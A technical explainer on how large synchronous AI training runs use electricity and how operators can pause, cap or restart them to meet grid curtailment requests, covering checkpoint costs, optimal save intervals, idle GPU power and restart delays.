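# Pausing, Throttling and Smoothing Large Synchronous AI Training Runs

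## How a synchronous training run works and draws power

Training a large AI model means adjusting up to trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. A single chip would take too long to do the arithmetic, so developers split it across many graphics processing units (GPUs), and the largest runs now use 100,000 or more. Most of these runs are synchronous, which means every chip must finish its share of a step and exchange results before any chip begins the next one.

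This makes a training run an unusual load on an electricity grid. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *EasyRider* that a cloud data center runs tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs, and its total demand changes slowly, over minutes or hours. Its operator can save power by pausing some jobs while the rest keep running. A synchronous run is a single job, so pausing part of it ordinarily halts the whole run.

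Grid operators increasingly want large customers to accept curtailment, a temporary reduction in a site's electricity use at the request of a grid operator or utility. Google, for example, reported in March 2026 that it had contracted 1 gigawatt of curtailment with US utilities (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing*).

### One training step

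At the start of each step, the software splits a batch of training data among groups of GPUs. In the forward pass, each group runs its share through the model and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, the group works back through the model's layers to compute the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss.

Each group has processed different data, so each ends up with a different gradient. The all-reduce settles the difference: all chips sum or average their gradients. With N groups, the average is

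ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

If two groups compute gradients of 0.2 and 0.6 for some weight, both hold the average, 0.4, after the all-reduce. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, then updates the model on every chip. All copies of the model start the step identical and apply the same gradient, so they end it identical. Developers accept the waiting because, if the shares are equal, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one very large machine had processed the whole batch.

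Devices also spend part of each step waiting, because training cannot advance until every device has completed the gradient exchange. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes this rule as bulk-synchronous parallelism. Engineers hide some of the communication by sending the first finished gradients while the backward pass is still computing the others, but most runs still have a significant pause for synchronization at the end of the step.

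In simplified form, the length of a step is the slowest group's computing time plus the time for any communication that does not overlap with computing. If every group but one finishes computing in 1.6 seconds and the last takes 1.8, the whole run loses 0.2 seconds on every step for as long as that group stays slow.

A chip that holds up the others in this way is a straggler. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, count any worker that lags behind the rest, whatever the reason. In the ByteDance traces they studied, stragglers slowed over two-fifths of the jobs by at least 10 percent. Broken machines were not a significant cause. More often, engineers had split the model unevenly, some chips had received longer texts than others, or a program had paused to clean up its memory. A healthy chip can also become a straggler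 if someone lowers its power limit.

A failed chip stops the run unless special provisions are in place, whereas a slow chip makes each step longer. The average above needs all N gradients, and *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that losing any one group makes ordinary synchronization impossible.

### How the GPUs divide the work

The "groups" in that account exist because a large model does not fit in one GPU's memory. Developers combine several ways of dividing the work.

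- **Data parallelism** gives each group a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. The groups need to synchronize gradients only once per step.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits the calculations inside each layer among several GPUs. These must combine partial results in every layer, so developers keep them on the fastest links available.
- **Pipeline parallelism** places consecutive layers on different GPUs and passes small portions of the batch, called microbatches, from one stage to the next. It needs little communication, but some GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains.

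A replica is a group of chips that together hold one full copy of the model and process their own share of the data. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (2026) gives a small example with 32 GPUs. The pipeline has four stages, and four GPUs share the layers in each stage, so each replica takes 16 GPUs and the 32 GPUs hold two replicas. Replicas in the largest runs are much bigger. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta, where one replica consists of thousands of GPUs.

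Fully sharded data parallelism, a common method, does not fit the definition neatly. Each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the other slices from other GPUs just before it needs them. If the slices are spread over all the GPUs in the run, the run stores the model exactly once and so has a single replica, even though every GPU works on different data. Developers can also confine the slices to smaller groups, so that 1,024 GPUs sharded in groups of 256 hold four replicas. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes this variant along with the other methods. The number of replicas matters when operators want to remove chips from a run, because they can remove a group without losing part of the model only if another group has a copy.

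### From the grid to the chip

Electric power is voltage times current, so as the voltage falls between the grid and a GPU, the current needed to deliver the same power rises. In the layout that Jensen and colleagues describe, the utility delivers power at 13.8 kilovolts. An on-site substation lowers the voltage, and switchgear routes the power through uninterruptible power supplies and then distribution units to the racks. The uninterruptible power supplies store energy to keep the equipment running through brief outages. The processors run at about 1 volt.

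The last stages of power conversion take place inside the rack. According to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026), a rack typically takes in alternating current at 400 to 480 volts, a power supply unit converts it to direct current at 48 to 54 volts, and a voltage regulator close to the GPU makes the final reduction. A GPU that draws 1,000 watts at 1 volt takes in about 1,000 amperes, so engineers make that reduction as close to the GPU as possible. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Grid to Chip* that a 1-megawatt (MW) rack would need some 20,000 amperes at 48 volts, which is one reason the industry is moving to 800 volts.

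*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs in five buildings. Power enters through main switchboards rated at around 3 MW each, passes through smaller switchboards, and reaches the racks through panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts (kW), enough for roughly four GPU racks. Each device along the way has its own limit, so one switchboard can run short of power while another has some to spare. Circuit breakers enforce these limits and trip sooner when the overload is larger. A panel may tolerate a 10 percent overload for 17 minutes but trip within a minute at 40 percent.

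Each GPU rack at the site has a budget of 49.2 kW, and its 36 GPUs with their memory account for 34.6 kW, or just over 70 percent. This share is a little high because the budget assumes that the parts of a rack never all peak together. Their separate peaks add up to about 56 kW, and the GPUs' share of that total is 62 percent. The switch chips that link the GPUs take 9.4 kW, and the ordinary processors with their memory take 3.6 kW. Network cards, optical modules, drives, fans and conversion losses use the rest.

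The GPUs' share of the whole site's power is smaller still. Meta first limited each GPU to 960 watts and later to 1,020. Both limits are below the chip's thermal design power (TDP) of 1,200 watts, the sustained draw that the chip and its cooling are designed for. At these limits, 83,000 GPUs can draw 80 to 85 MW, or 53 to 56 percent of the site's 150 MW. The network connecting the racks takes another 8 to 9 percent, and the rest covers other rack equipment, storage and data-processing servers, cooling, losses and reserves.

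### The example run

The worked examples below use one imaginary run, scaled down from Meta's site. It draws 100 MW, uses about 55,000 GPUs and takes two seconds per step. The GPUs draw 55 MW, at roughly 1 kW each, and everything else draws 45 MW. The run completes 1,800 steps an hour, each using about 56 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

These numbers are illustrative. Meta's 150 MW is a planning figure for the site's capacity, while the example assumes that the actual draw averages 100 MW and that a single run occupies the whole site. The two-second step is also fairly short. Salpekar and colleagues report normal steps of about 20 seconds in their largest runs, and Choukse and colleagues observed power dips at rates from about one a second to one every few tens of seconds. With 20-second steps, the example run would complete 180 steps an hour, each using ten times as much energy, so its hourly electricity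 use would be the same.

### What a curtailment request specifies

*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a report by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius on a trial in London, breaks a grid operator's signal into five parts: the notice before the event, the target power level, how long the site must hold that level, how fast it must ramp down, and how fast it may ramp back up.

A trial in Phoenix, Arizona, used typical terms. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that the computers had to cut their power by 25 percent, hold the cut for three hours, and take 15 minutes for each ramp. They also had to stay below their earlier power level afterwards, because catching up on lost work too quickly can create a new peak just as the old one ends.

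For the example run, those terms mean going from 100 MW to 75 MW at about 1.7 MW per minute. Over the three hours and the two ramps, the site uses about 81 megawatt-hours (MWh) less than it would at full power. The target covers the whole site, but the GPUs draw only 55 of its 100 MW. If they had to supply the entire 25 MW reduction, their power would have to fall by 45 percent. Cooling and conversion losses shrink along with the GPUs' load, so the real figure would be somewhat lower, but whenever the GPUs supply most of the reduction, their power falls by a larger percentage than the site's.

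Terms vary widely. *PowerSlider* (2026) reports that commercial and industrial customers commonly commit to cutting 5 to 20 percent of their load for two to four hours, with notice ranging from a day down to 10 minutes. Texas requires much more of one planned 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm. Under a July 2026 order, reported by the trade publication Utility Dive, the site must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by opening circuit breakers if necessary. The grid operator should give an hour's notice "when practicable." The site is not paid for this, whereas customers in voluntary programs usually are.

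The operator of a synchronous run has four basic responses to such a request:

1. **Stop.** A full stop halts all training computation until the event is over.
2. **Cap.** A power cap limits each chip's draw, which the chip meets by lowering its clock speed and voltage. The run continues, more slowly.
3. **Resize.** Some chips leave the run and the others carry on.
4. **Supply the difference from storage.** The run continues at full speed while a site battery provides part of its power, so that only the draw from the grid falls.

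Under an order like the one in Texas, a site that must cut its grid draw to zero has to disconnect or run its entire load on its own supply. Capping and resizing both leave some chips running, and even stopped equipment draws some power.

A GPU draws close to its TDP while it computes and can fall close to its idle power while it exchanges gradients. Since all the chips do this together, the run's total draw rises and falls with every step, over seconds or less, whether or not the grid is short of power. These power swings are easy to confuse with curtailment, which lasts for minutes or hours and is done in response to a grid need.

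Curtailment can also be very fast, so speed of response does not separate the two. Patel and colleagues list a Texas program, Fast Frequency Response, that requires the full reduction within a quarter of a second. It counts as curtailment because customers must then hold the reduction for up to 15 minutes.

Filling a 25 MW dip that lasts half a second takes about 3.5 kWh, while holding a 25 MW reduction for three hours takes 75 MWh, more than 20,000 times as much. A battery just large enough for the dip would be empty half a second into the three-hour reduction.

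## What a checkpoint costs and how often to take one

A run can pick up where it left off only if its state survives the stop. Developers already save copies of that state, called checkpoints, regularly because in a large run a chip fails every few hours, or even several times an hour. The schedule they choose with failures in mind also affects how much training a run loses when it has to stop for the grid.

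### What a checkpoint contains

To resume training exactly, a checkpoint must include more than the weights. Most large runs use the Adam optimizer or a close relative, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of the next change. The checkpoint must include both averages. It also records the run's position in the training data, so that the run neither repeats nor skips a batch. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds the state of the random number generator and of the schedulers, such as the one that adjusts the learning rate. A checkpoint can omit gradients, because runs normally save between steps and the next step computes new ones.

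Developers usually train in mixed precision. The forward and backward passes use a 16-bit copy of the weights, while the optimizer updates a 32-bit copy, so that small changes do not vanish in rounding. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count the bytes for each weight, or parameter, as follows:

2 (16-bit weight) + 4 (32-bit weight) + 4 + 4 (the two averages) = 14 bytes

A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes (TB). Software can leave out the 16-bit copy and recreate it by rounding the 32-bit one, which reduces the total to 12 TB. Real checkpoints are close to this size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster that the company helps run, reports that each save of a 102-billion-parameter model takes 1,295 gigabytes (GB), or 12.7 bytes per parameter.

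Every replica holds the same weights and optimizer state, so only one has to write them. Salpekar and colleagues describe this arrangement at Meta, where the run saves its full state every 100 steps. Each GPU has a different position in the training data, but that position takes very little space to store, and the run records it at every step.

Suppose the example run trains a trillion-parameter model with ten replicas of 5,500 GPUs. Each GPU in the replica that writes the checkpoint then holds about 2.5 GB of it. At 12 GB per second, a typical rate for an older link, the GPU can copy its share to its host computer's memory in about 0.2 seconds. Shared storage is much slower. The machines in Lablup's study averaged a combined 40 GB per second during saves, and at that rate the full 14 TB checkpoint would take almost six minutes. Their storage had a maximum rate of 250 GB per second, but usually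 50 or more machines wrote at once, and the average write request spent 93 percent of its time in a queue.

Developers can also save less each time. Sun and colleagues save a layer only once it has changed enough since its last save. In their tests on post-training, the further training of an already capable model, this cut the total volume of data saved by a factor of up to 22.6. A restored model then mixes layers from different steps, and its loss after a restart differed by up to 0.54 percent from that of an uninterrupted run.

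### Four ways to save

With a **blocking write**, every GPU stops until the hosts have written the checkpoint. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that this stalled a 256-billion-parameter model for 13 seconds, whether it ran on 8,192 or 16,384 GPUs. Saving after every step cut the GPUs' useful work to 43 percent of normal.

In a **background write**, the GPUs copy the checkpoint to host memory, and the hosts then send it to storage while training continues. The copy can also overlap with the forward and backward passes, because the weights change only when the optimizer runs. If the copy is unfinished when the optimizer is ready to run, the GPUs have to wait. They may also have to wait if the previous checkpoint has not reached storage by the time the next one is due, since host memory would otherwise fill up.

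Copying a checkpoint can slow training even when training doesn't wait for the copy to finish. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) reports that saving in a background thread lengthened steps sevenfold, because it competed with training for the link between GPU and host. The test cluster used consumer graphics cards, so a run on data-center hardware may slow less, but the problem isn't limited to consumer cards. In *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang et al., 2025), a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on four machines had a normal step of 1.77 seconds. Saving at every step made steps 9.5 times as long with blocking writes and 8.45 times as long with background writes. Background writing helps little if checkpoints are produced faster than the machines can store them. Splitting the checkpoint among the four machines helped more, reducing step time to 3.5 times normal.

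Better engineering can remove most of the remaining stall. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a background method that made the stall negligible in tests that saved at every step on up to 256 GPUs. *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) spreads the copy over several steps. By the time the last piece reaches the host, the earlier pieces are out of date, so the GPUs also send the gradients for those pieces and the host's processor applies the missing updates. Gradients are much smaller than the full state, so the GPUs wait less.

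**Copies in other machines' memory** avoid slow storage. Each machine keeps its part of the checkpoint in its own memory and sends a second copy to a partner when the training network is idle. If a machine fails, its replacement fetches the copy from the partner. ByteDance's version stalled training for 0.02 seconds per save on the same 16,384 GPUs, and the run kept 99 percent of its normal efficiency while saving at every step. Zhao and colleagues also saved at every step, on 128 GPUs, which added less than 3 percent to training time. They copy only the state that no other GPU holds. The copy is lost if two partners fail together, so they also make an ordinary checkpoint occasionally, for instance every 500 steps.

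Memory loses its contents when the power goes off, which is a serious weakness if the run is stopping because power is short. Han and colleagues therefore keep copies in three places. A copy in the machine's own memory survives a software crash, and a copy in a neighboring machine's memory survives the loss of the first machine. They choose a neighbor in the same rack to keep traffic local, so a power failure in that rack destroys both copies and leaves only the one in remote storage. Their system sends small compressed updates to memory at every step and a full checkpoint to storage every 50 steps.

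On 16 GPUs, it lengthened the steps of 40-billion-parameter models by 10.7 to 15.1 percent, and with 20-billion-parameter models each save took 3.1 to 3.2 seconds. These results are worse than ByteDance's, but with a 40-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, each GPU has about 35 GB to save, compared with 2.5 GB in the example run.

Bhardwaj and colleagues save a checkpoint at every step without using the GPUs to do it. The gradients already cross the network during the all-reduce, so a switch can send an extra copy of the finished gradients to a few separate CPU machines. Those machines hold their own copy of the weights and optimizer state and apply the same update as the GPUs, so the GPUs don't have to copy anything or wait. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured no slowdown in tests with 12 training machines, up to four CPU machines, and models of up to 13 billion parameters. The method needs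 programmable switches with spare ports, and enough CPU machines to finish each update before the next one arrives. Nobody has yet shown it working on a run of tens of thousands of GPUs.

### The best interval between saves

Saving more often takes more time away from training but leaves less work to repeat after a failure. Let δ be the training time lost to one save, T the training time between saves, and M the mean time between failures.

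Saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys T/2 of work. With one failure per M, that comes to a fraction T/(2M). The total overhead is

C(T) = δ/T + T/(2M)

It is lowest where its derivative, −δ/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero:

T = √(2δM), where C = √(2δ/M)

This is called the Young/Daly formula. At the best interval, the two kinds of loss are equal. After each failure, the run also loses time loading the checkpoint and rebuilding the job, but that time does not depend on T, so it does not affect the best interval. The formula assumes that failures occur at random at a steady rate and that a save is short compared with the time between failures.

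An hour is a reasonable value of M for the example run. Meta's Llama 3 training run, whose failure record researchers still use as a benchmark, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. At the same rate per GPU, a run with 55,000 GPUs would fail every 55 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which scales to one every 33 minutes at 55,000.

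With δ = 10 seconds and M = 3,600 seconds, the best interval is √72,000, or 268 seconds. That is about four and a half minutes, or 134 steps. In each hour the run spends about 134 seconds saving and loses another 134 seconds of work to the average failure, for a total overhead of 7.5 percent. Cheaper saves change the answer as follows:

| Training time lost per save (δ) | Best interval (T) | Steps between saves | Total overhead |
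|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 268 s | 134 | 7.5% |
| 1 s | 85 s | 42 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 s | 27 s | 13 | 0.75% |
| 0.01 s | 8.5 s | 4 | 0.24% |

Because of the square root, cutting the stall from each save to a hundredth cuts the overhead to a tenth. Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula, counting the interval in steps, and conclude that shortening the stall matters more than choosing the right interval. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter model that crashed every ten minutes. Switching from the slowest save method to the fastest cut the stall from 36.8 seconds to 0.175, shortened the best interval from 472 steps to 32, and almost doubled training speed. Most of that gain came from ordinary improvements. A well-tuned background save with a stall of about one second came within 2.3 percent of the fastest method's training speed.

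Saving at every two-second step is the best choice for the example run only if each save stalls training for less than about 0.6 milliseconds. If the steps took 20 seconds, as in Meta's largest runs, the threshold would be about 56 milliseconds, well above ByteDance's 20-millisecond stall.

For background saves, the formula can give an interval shorter than the time a checkpoint takes to reach storage, because δ counts only the time that training loses. Suppose a save stalls the example run for 0.2 seconds but takes 350 seconds to write. The formula gives an interval of 38 seconds, which is too short for the storage. Even if the hosts write one checkpoint after another without a break, the newest complete one is always between 350 and 700 seconds old. The average failure then loses 525 seconds of work, or 14.6 percent of each hour. That is worse than the ten-second blocking save, although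 a blocking save that fast would need storage that can take in 1.4 TB per second, 35 times what the machines in Lablup's study averaged. Copies in memory can avoid this delay because they can be complete within a step or so, regardless of storage speed.

Checkpoints also take up storage. Saving 14 TB every 268 seconds, the example run would write 4.5 petabytes a day, so it would have to delete old checkpoints almost as fast as it made new ones.

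Developers sometimes leave more time between saves than the formula gives. Lablup monitored its cluster for 55 days in 2025, while 60 of its 63 machines trained one model. Runs ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours of training, which gives an M of 56.2 hours. Saves took roughly 18 to 32 seconds, estimated from storage traffic sampled every half minute, and the GPUs may have waited for only part of that time. For the longest phase of training, the formula gives an interval of 45 minutes, but the team saved every 134 minutes.

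The mistake of saving at a third of the ideal frequency raised the overhead only from about 1.3 percent to 2.2 percent, because an interval k times the best one multiplies the overhead by (k + 1/k)/2. In a later phase the team saved every 82 minutes instead of the ideal 58, and the overhead was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum. Saving took only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the time in every phase, so there was little reason not to do it more often.

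Saving too rarely wastes far more compute when failures are frequent. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that the Llama 3 run wasted 1.7 million GPU-hours, about 8 percent of its total, by saving only every 30 minutes. They estimate that saving every 32 steps, or about every two and a half minutes, would have reduced the waste to just over 300,000 GPU-hours. The formula gives nearly the same answer. If a save takes 1.3 seconds, as they assume, and a failure occurs every 3.1 hours, the best interval is 169 seconds and the overhead is 1.5 percent.

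### A planned pause is different from a failure

A failure arrives without warning, and the run loses everything since its last complete checkpoint. In the example run that averages half of 268 seconds, which is about 2,050 GPU-hours of work and 3.7 MWh of electricity. An operator who knows that a pause is coming can finish the current step, save, and then stop. If s is the length of a step and w the time until the checkpoint is complete, the run needs a notice period of

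n ≥ s + w

If a step takes two seconds and a save takes ten, a run with 12 seconds' warning can finish its current step and save before it pauses, so it repeats no work when it resumes. The save replaces the next scheduled one, so the pause adds almost no checkpointing time.

Lablup lost an average of 0.98 hours of training in each of its 23 abnormal endings, a little less than half the usual interval between saves, which is consistent with the theory. The losses fell into two groups. Operators lost only three to six minutes when they ended a run themselves shortly after a save, but two to three hours when a run failed unexpectedly in the middle of an interval or later.

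Advance notice of a stop therefore helps most with runs that rarely fail, because they save checkpoints less often and so lose more work when stopped without warning. In an unannounced stop, the example run would lose about two minutes of work on average, and a run on Lablup's cluster would lose about an hour.

An operator who expects unannounced stops should count them as failures when choosing the interval, but should leave announced pauses out of M. One unannounced stop a day would shorten the example run's best interval only from 268 seconds to 263, because that run already fails 24 times a day. On Lablup's cluster, one a day would reduce M from 56 hours to 17 and the best interval from 45 minutes to 25.

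Most curtailment programs give at least ten minutes' notice, which is enough even for the six-minute write to slow storage. If the machines must be off at the deadline, the operator should start the save as late as is safe, because any training done after the snapshot is lost. If only the GPUs have to stop, the hosts can keep writing the checkpoint during the pause.

A request is hardest to handle when it gives less notice than a save takes. Suppose the example run needs ten seconds to save but gets only five seconds' warning. If the site then loses all power, the half-written checkpoint is useless. In Han and colleagues' system, for instance, a coordinator marks a checkpoint as complete only after every GPU's piece has reached storage, and a restarting run ignores unmarked checkpoints. The run goes back to the previous checkpoint and loses 134 seconds of work on average, as it would after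 a failure. It can avoid this only if backup power keeps the hosts, network and storage running for a few more seconds.

Most requests are for a reduction in power, not a full shutdown. The GPUs can then stop computing while their memory stays on, and the save can happen after the deadline. The software can discard a half-finished step and repeat it later, unless the optimizer has started its update. That update has to finish, or some weights would be a step ahead of the others. Zhao and colleagues handle a similar problem after failures, when some groups of GPUs may have completed a step that others have not. In their system, each machine keeps its two most recent snapshots of the optimizer state, and a controller returns all the machines to the latest step they share.

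With software like this, the example run can limit its loss to one two-second step even with a quarter of a second's notice, as long as the memory keeps its power. If the memory might lose power, the run needs a recent copy somewhere that won't. The extra machines in Bhardwaj and colleagues' design could provide one, since they hold a complete copy after every step. There are few of them, so a site could give them their own backup power and let them write the checkpoint to storage after the GPUs lose power.

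## Stopping a run and starting it again

Once a run has saved its state, the operator can stop it and decide how much equipment to switch off. Switching off more saves more power, but the restart takes longer and more can go wrong. There are three depths of full stop:

- **Pausing in place.** The training software finishes a step and doesn't begin another. The processes keep running and the model stays in GPU memory, so training can resume within seconds.
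- **Unloading.** The state moves to host memory or disk, and the training processes exit. The servers stay on. To resume, the operator has to launch the processes again, which usually takes minutes.
- **Powering off.** The state goes to storage that keeps its contents without power, and the servers shut down. The restart then also includes booting every server and checking that it works.

### How much power remains

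An idle GPU draws more power if a program has it open. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) measured an NVIDIA H100, which has a TDP of 700 watts. It drew 71.8 watts with nothing loaded and 121.7 watts once a program had opened a CUDA context, the working environment a program needs to use an NVIDIA GPU. Opening the context raises the chip's clock from 345 megahertz to its maximum of 1,980, and the clock stays there even when the chip is idle.

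Vadari filled up to 64 GB of the H100's memory, and its power draw changed by less than half a watt, because this kind of memory continually refreshes all its cells, whether or not they hold useful data. Moving a model out of GPU memory therefore saves almost no power by itself. The 50-watt saving comes when the program closes its context and the clock drops.

Other measurements are consistent with this. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that H100s at a US national laboratory drew 72.5 watts when idle and 668 watts in a stress test. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) covers 756 GPUs of six types, monitored for 31 days. GPUs of every type drew substantially more power with an inactive program loaded than with no program. One L40S, a smaller card, drew about 110 watts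 instead of 35.

If the GPUs in the example run have a TDP of 1,200 watts, like Meta's, and idle at the same fractions of TDP as the H100, each would draw about 209 watts when paused in place and 123 watts when unloaded. The totals would be about 11.5 MW and 6.8 MW. The figures for pausing in place may be too low, because the A100 and L40S that Vadari tested drew 27 to 29 percent of their TDP with a context open, compared with 17 percent for the H100.

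The other 45 MW is harder to estimate. Scaling down the budget that Ardestani and colleagues describe gives roughly 15 MW for the switch chips inside the racks, 6 MW for the ordinary processors and their memory, and 8 to 9 MW for the network between racks. Storage, cooling, losses and other equipment make up the rest. The processors can save a lot of power when idle. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests, each drew 64 watts when idle and 339 under heavy load. Cooling needs less power when there is less heat to remove. Network equipment saves much less if it has to keep its links up. The table assumes that this 45 MW falls by a third to a half while the servers stay on, and that network, storage and cooling equipment still draws about 10 to 15 MW after they shut down.

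| State of the example run | GPUs | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 55 MW | 45 MW | 100 MW |
| Paused in place | 11.5 MW | 23–30 MW | 34–42 MW |
| Unloaded | 7 MW | 23–30 MW | 29–37 MW |
| Powered off | 0 | 10–15 MW | 10–15 MW |

All of these are far below the 75 MW that a 25 percent reduction requires. Pausing in place achieves most of the saving. Unloading saves only about 5 MW more, which is less than the uncertainty about the switches and cooling.

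A paused run might also save some power by lowering its GPUs' clocks. Lei and colleagues built a prototype that did this whenever a loaded GPU went idle. It saved energy but substantially slowed responses to users, which is a serious drawback for a chatbot but would hardly matter for a training run about to pause for an hour.

### What can go wrong during a stop

An operator can't safely pause a synchronous run by freezing a few of its machines, because the other GPUs would continue to the next data exchange and wait there. Zhao and colleagues note that NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, times out by default after waiting ten minutes for a GPU that doesn't respond. A run paused this way for a half-hour curtailment would therefore crash after about ten minutes.

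The GPUs would also look busy while they waited. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes jobs in which communication had locked up, yet the standard monitoring tool still showed 100 percent utilization because it counts a GPU as busy whenever a program is scheduled on it. Power readings were a better guide, since healthy GPUs drew about 940 to 1,040 watts while computing and less when they had to wait. An operator who has promised to reduce power should therefore check the reduction with a power meter.

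A pause is safer if every process stops at the same boundary between steps, when no exchange is in progress. The processes also have to keep answering health checks. Zhao and colleagues' recovery system relies on a signal from the training processes every second, and would treat frozen ones as failed. Engineers could lengthen the timeouts instead, but real failures would then take longer to detect.

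Pausing in place also leaves the newest copy of the model in memory, where a fault can erase it. If a GPU fails during the pause, the run may have to go back to its last checkpoint, so it is worth saving a new one before pausing even if nobody plans to switch anything off.

Another risk of powering off is that some servers may not come back. Published failure counts don't show how large this risk is. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions of a 32,000-GPU job by cause, including 38 system reboots, but those happened during training, not after a deliberate shutdown. They also report that rebooting often cured temporary faults in the operating system, so a power cycle can also fix some machines.

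Even a very low failure rate would matter to a large run. With eight GPUs per server, the example run has 6,875 servers. If one server in 10,000 failed to return to service, the chance of getting them all back would be only about 50%. At one in 1,000, about seven servers would be missing on average. The run would need spares, or software that lets it start with fewer GPUs.

Missing software licenses can also prevent a run from restarting. On Lablup's cluster, a training job needed 60 of the 63 machines at once. After one hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPU software licenses, so too few machines were available and automatic restarts failed for hours. The company later moved to licenses that are not tied to particular machines.

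### A restart, stage by stage

A run that was paused in place skips nearly all of the following stages, but one that was unloaded or powered off has to go through most of them. Because the run is synchronous, the slowest machine often determines how long this takes.

**Allocating machines.** *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 28,000 training jobs submitted to one ByteDance cluster in a week. A job typically waited about 100 seconds for enough machines to become free, and occasionally several hours. Salpekar and colleagues report that returning all the GPUs to Meta's cloud and requesting them again took up to five minutes. After a planned stop, this stage can take no time if the operator keeps the machines reserved and doesn't lend them to other jobs.

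**Loading software and checking health.** Each machine fetches a container image, which packages the operating software and libraries the job needs. Fetching ByteDance's 25 to 40 GB images takes only 20 to 40 seconds because machines can start before the whole image arrives. Installing additional packages, starting monitoring programs and running health checks take another 100 to 300 seconds, making this the longest startup stage on the cluster.

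Larger jobs tend to take longer to start because they are more likely to include a slow machine. In one job with 11,520 GPUs, most machines installed their packages within 60 seconds, but a few took 92 seconds, and all 1,440 machines had to wait for them. Across jobs with more than 1,000 GPUs, the slowest machine typically took about 1.5 times as long as the median one, and sometimes four times as long.

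The machines can also cause the delay by all requesting the same file at once. In another 11,520-GPU job, most machines installed one package in six seconds, but some needed 90 seconds because the server supplying it began limiting requests. The same problem crashed a 2,016-GPU job before training began.

**Launching processes.** The software starts a process for each GPU and opens its CUDA context. Launching took 21 seconds in the 11,520-GPU language-model job that Li and colleagues break down in full. *No-Restart Elasticity in an Adaptive Runtime System for Cloud-Native HPC* (2026) reports that opening the context takes several seconds per process and that launch time grows with the number of machines. In the paper's scientific-computing jobs, the checkpoint was held in memory and took only tens of milliseconds to save and restore. Shutting down and relaunching the processes accounted for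 85 to 95 percent of the time needed to change a job's size.

**Building communication groups.** Every GPU has to learn the addresses of the GPUs it will exchange data with and open connections to them. Each GPU belongs to several groups, such as one for sharing the calculations within a layer and another for averaging gradients. *TrainMover* (2024) reports seven groups per machine in a job with only 64 GPUs, and setting them up took about 50 seconds. The number of connections grows with the number of machines, groups and parallel channels in each group.

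Poor software makes this much slower. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that a standard setup took 1,047 seconds on 2,048 GPUs. The processes exchanged addresses through a central store that handled one request at a time, and replacing it with a faster store cut the setup to 361 seconds. The processes also all waited for each other whenever they created a group, so the waiting grew with the square of the number of GPUs. Creating the groups in a more careful order made it grow linearly, and setup then took under five seconds on 2,048 GPUs and under 30 seconds on more than 10,000.

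The problem returns at larger scales. Even with Meta's customized version of NCCL, Salpekar and colleagues needed 17 seconds to start all connections on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, or about twelve times as long for six times as many GPUs. A curve through those two points gives about 90 seconds for the example run. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that ordinary NCCL takes more than four minutes on 96,000 GPUs and that Meta's version is up to 11 times faster. That comparison covers only the default group, whereas Salpekar and colleagues timed all the connections.

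**Loading the checkpoint.** Of the steps timed in ByteDance's language-model job, this took the longest, at 3 minutes 13 seconds. A model that also handled images took over ten minutes on about a quarter as many machines, because its checkpoint was much larger. Lablup's cluster took an average of 33 minutes to load the checkpoint and training data, although it had only 504 GPUs. Its storage delivered 151 GB per second on average, about a fifth of its maximum rate, and the speed dropped toward the end in all 20 restarts that Lablup examined.

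Every replica has to load a checkpoint when the run restarts, although only one has to write it. In the example run, if each of the ten replicas read the 14 TB checkpoint from storage, they would read 140 TB in total, which would take more than 15 minutes at 151 GB per second. If one replica reads the checkpoint and sends copies to the others over the training network, the reading takes about a minute and a half. Salpekar and colleagues use a similar method to restore a failed replica. For a planned stop, each server could also keep its own GPUs' state in host memory. Each GPU would then load only 2.5 GB, which takes a fraction of a second.

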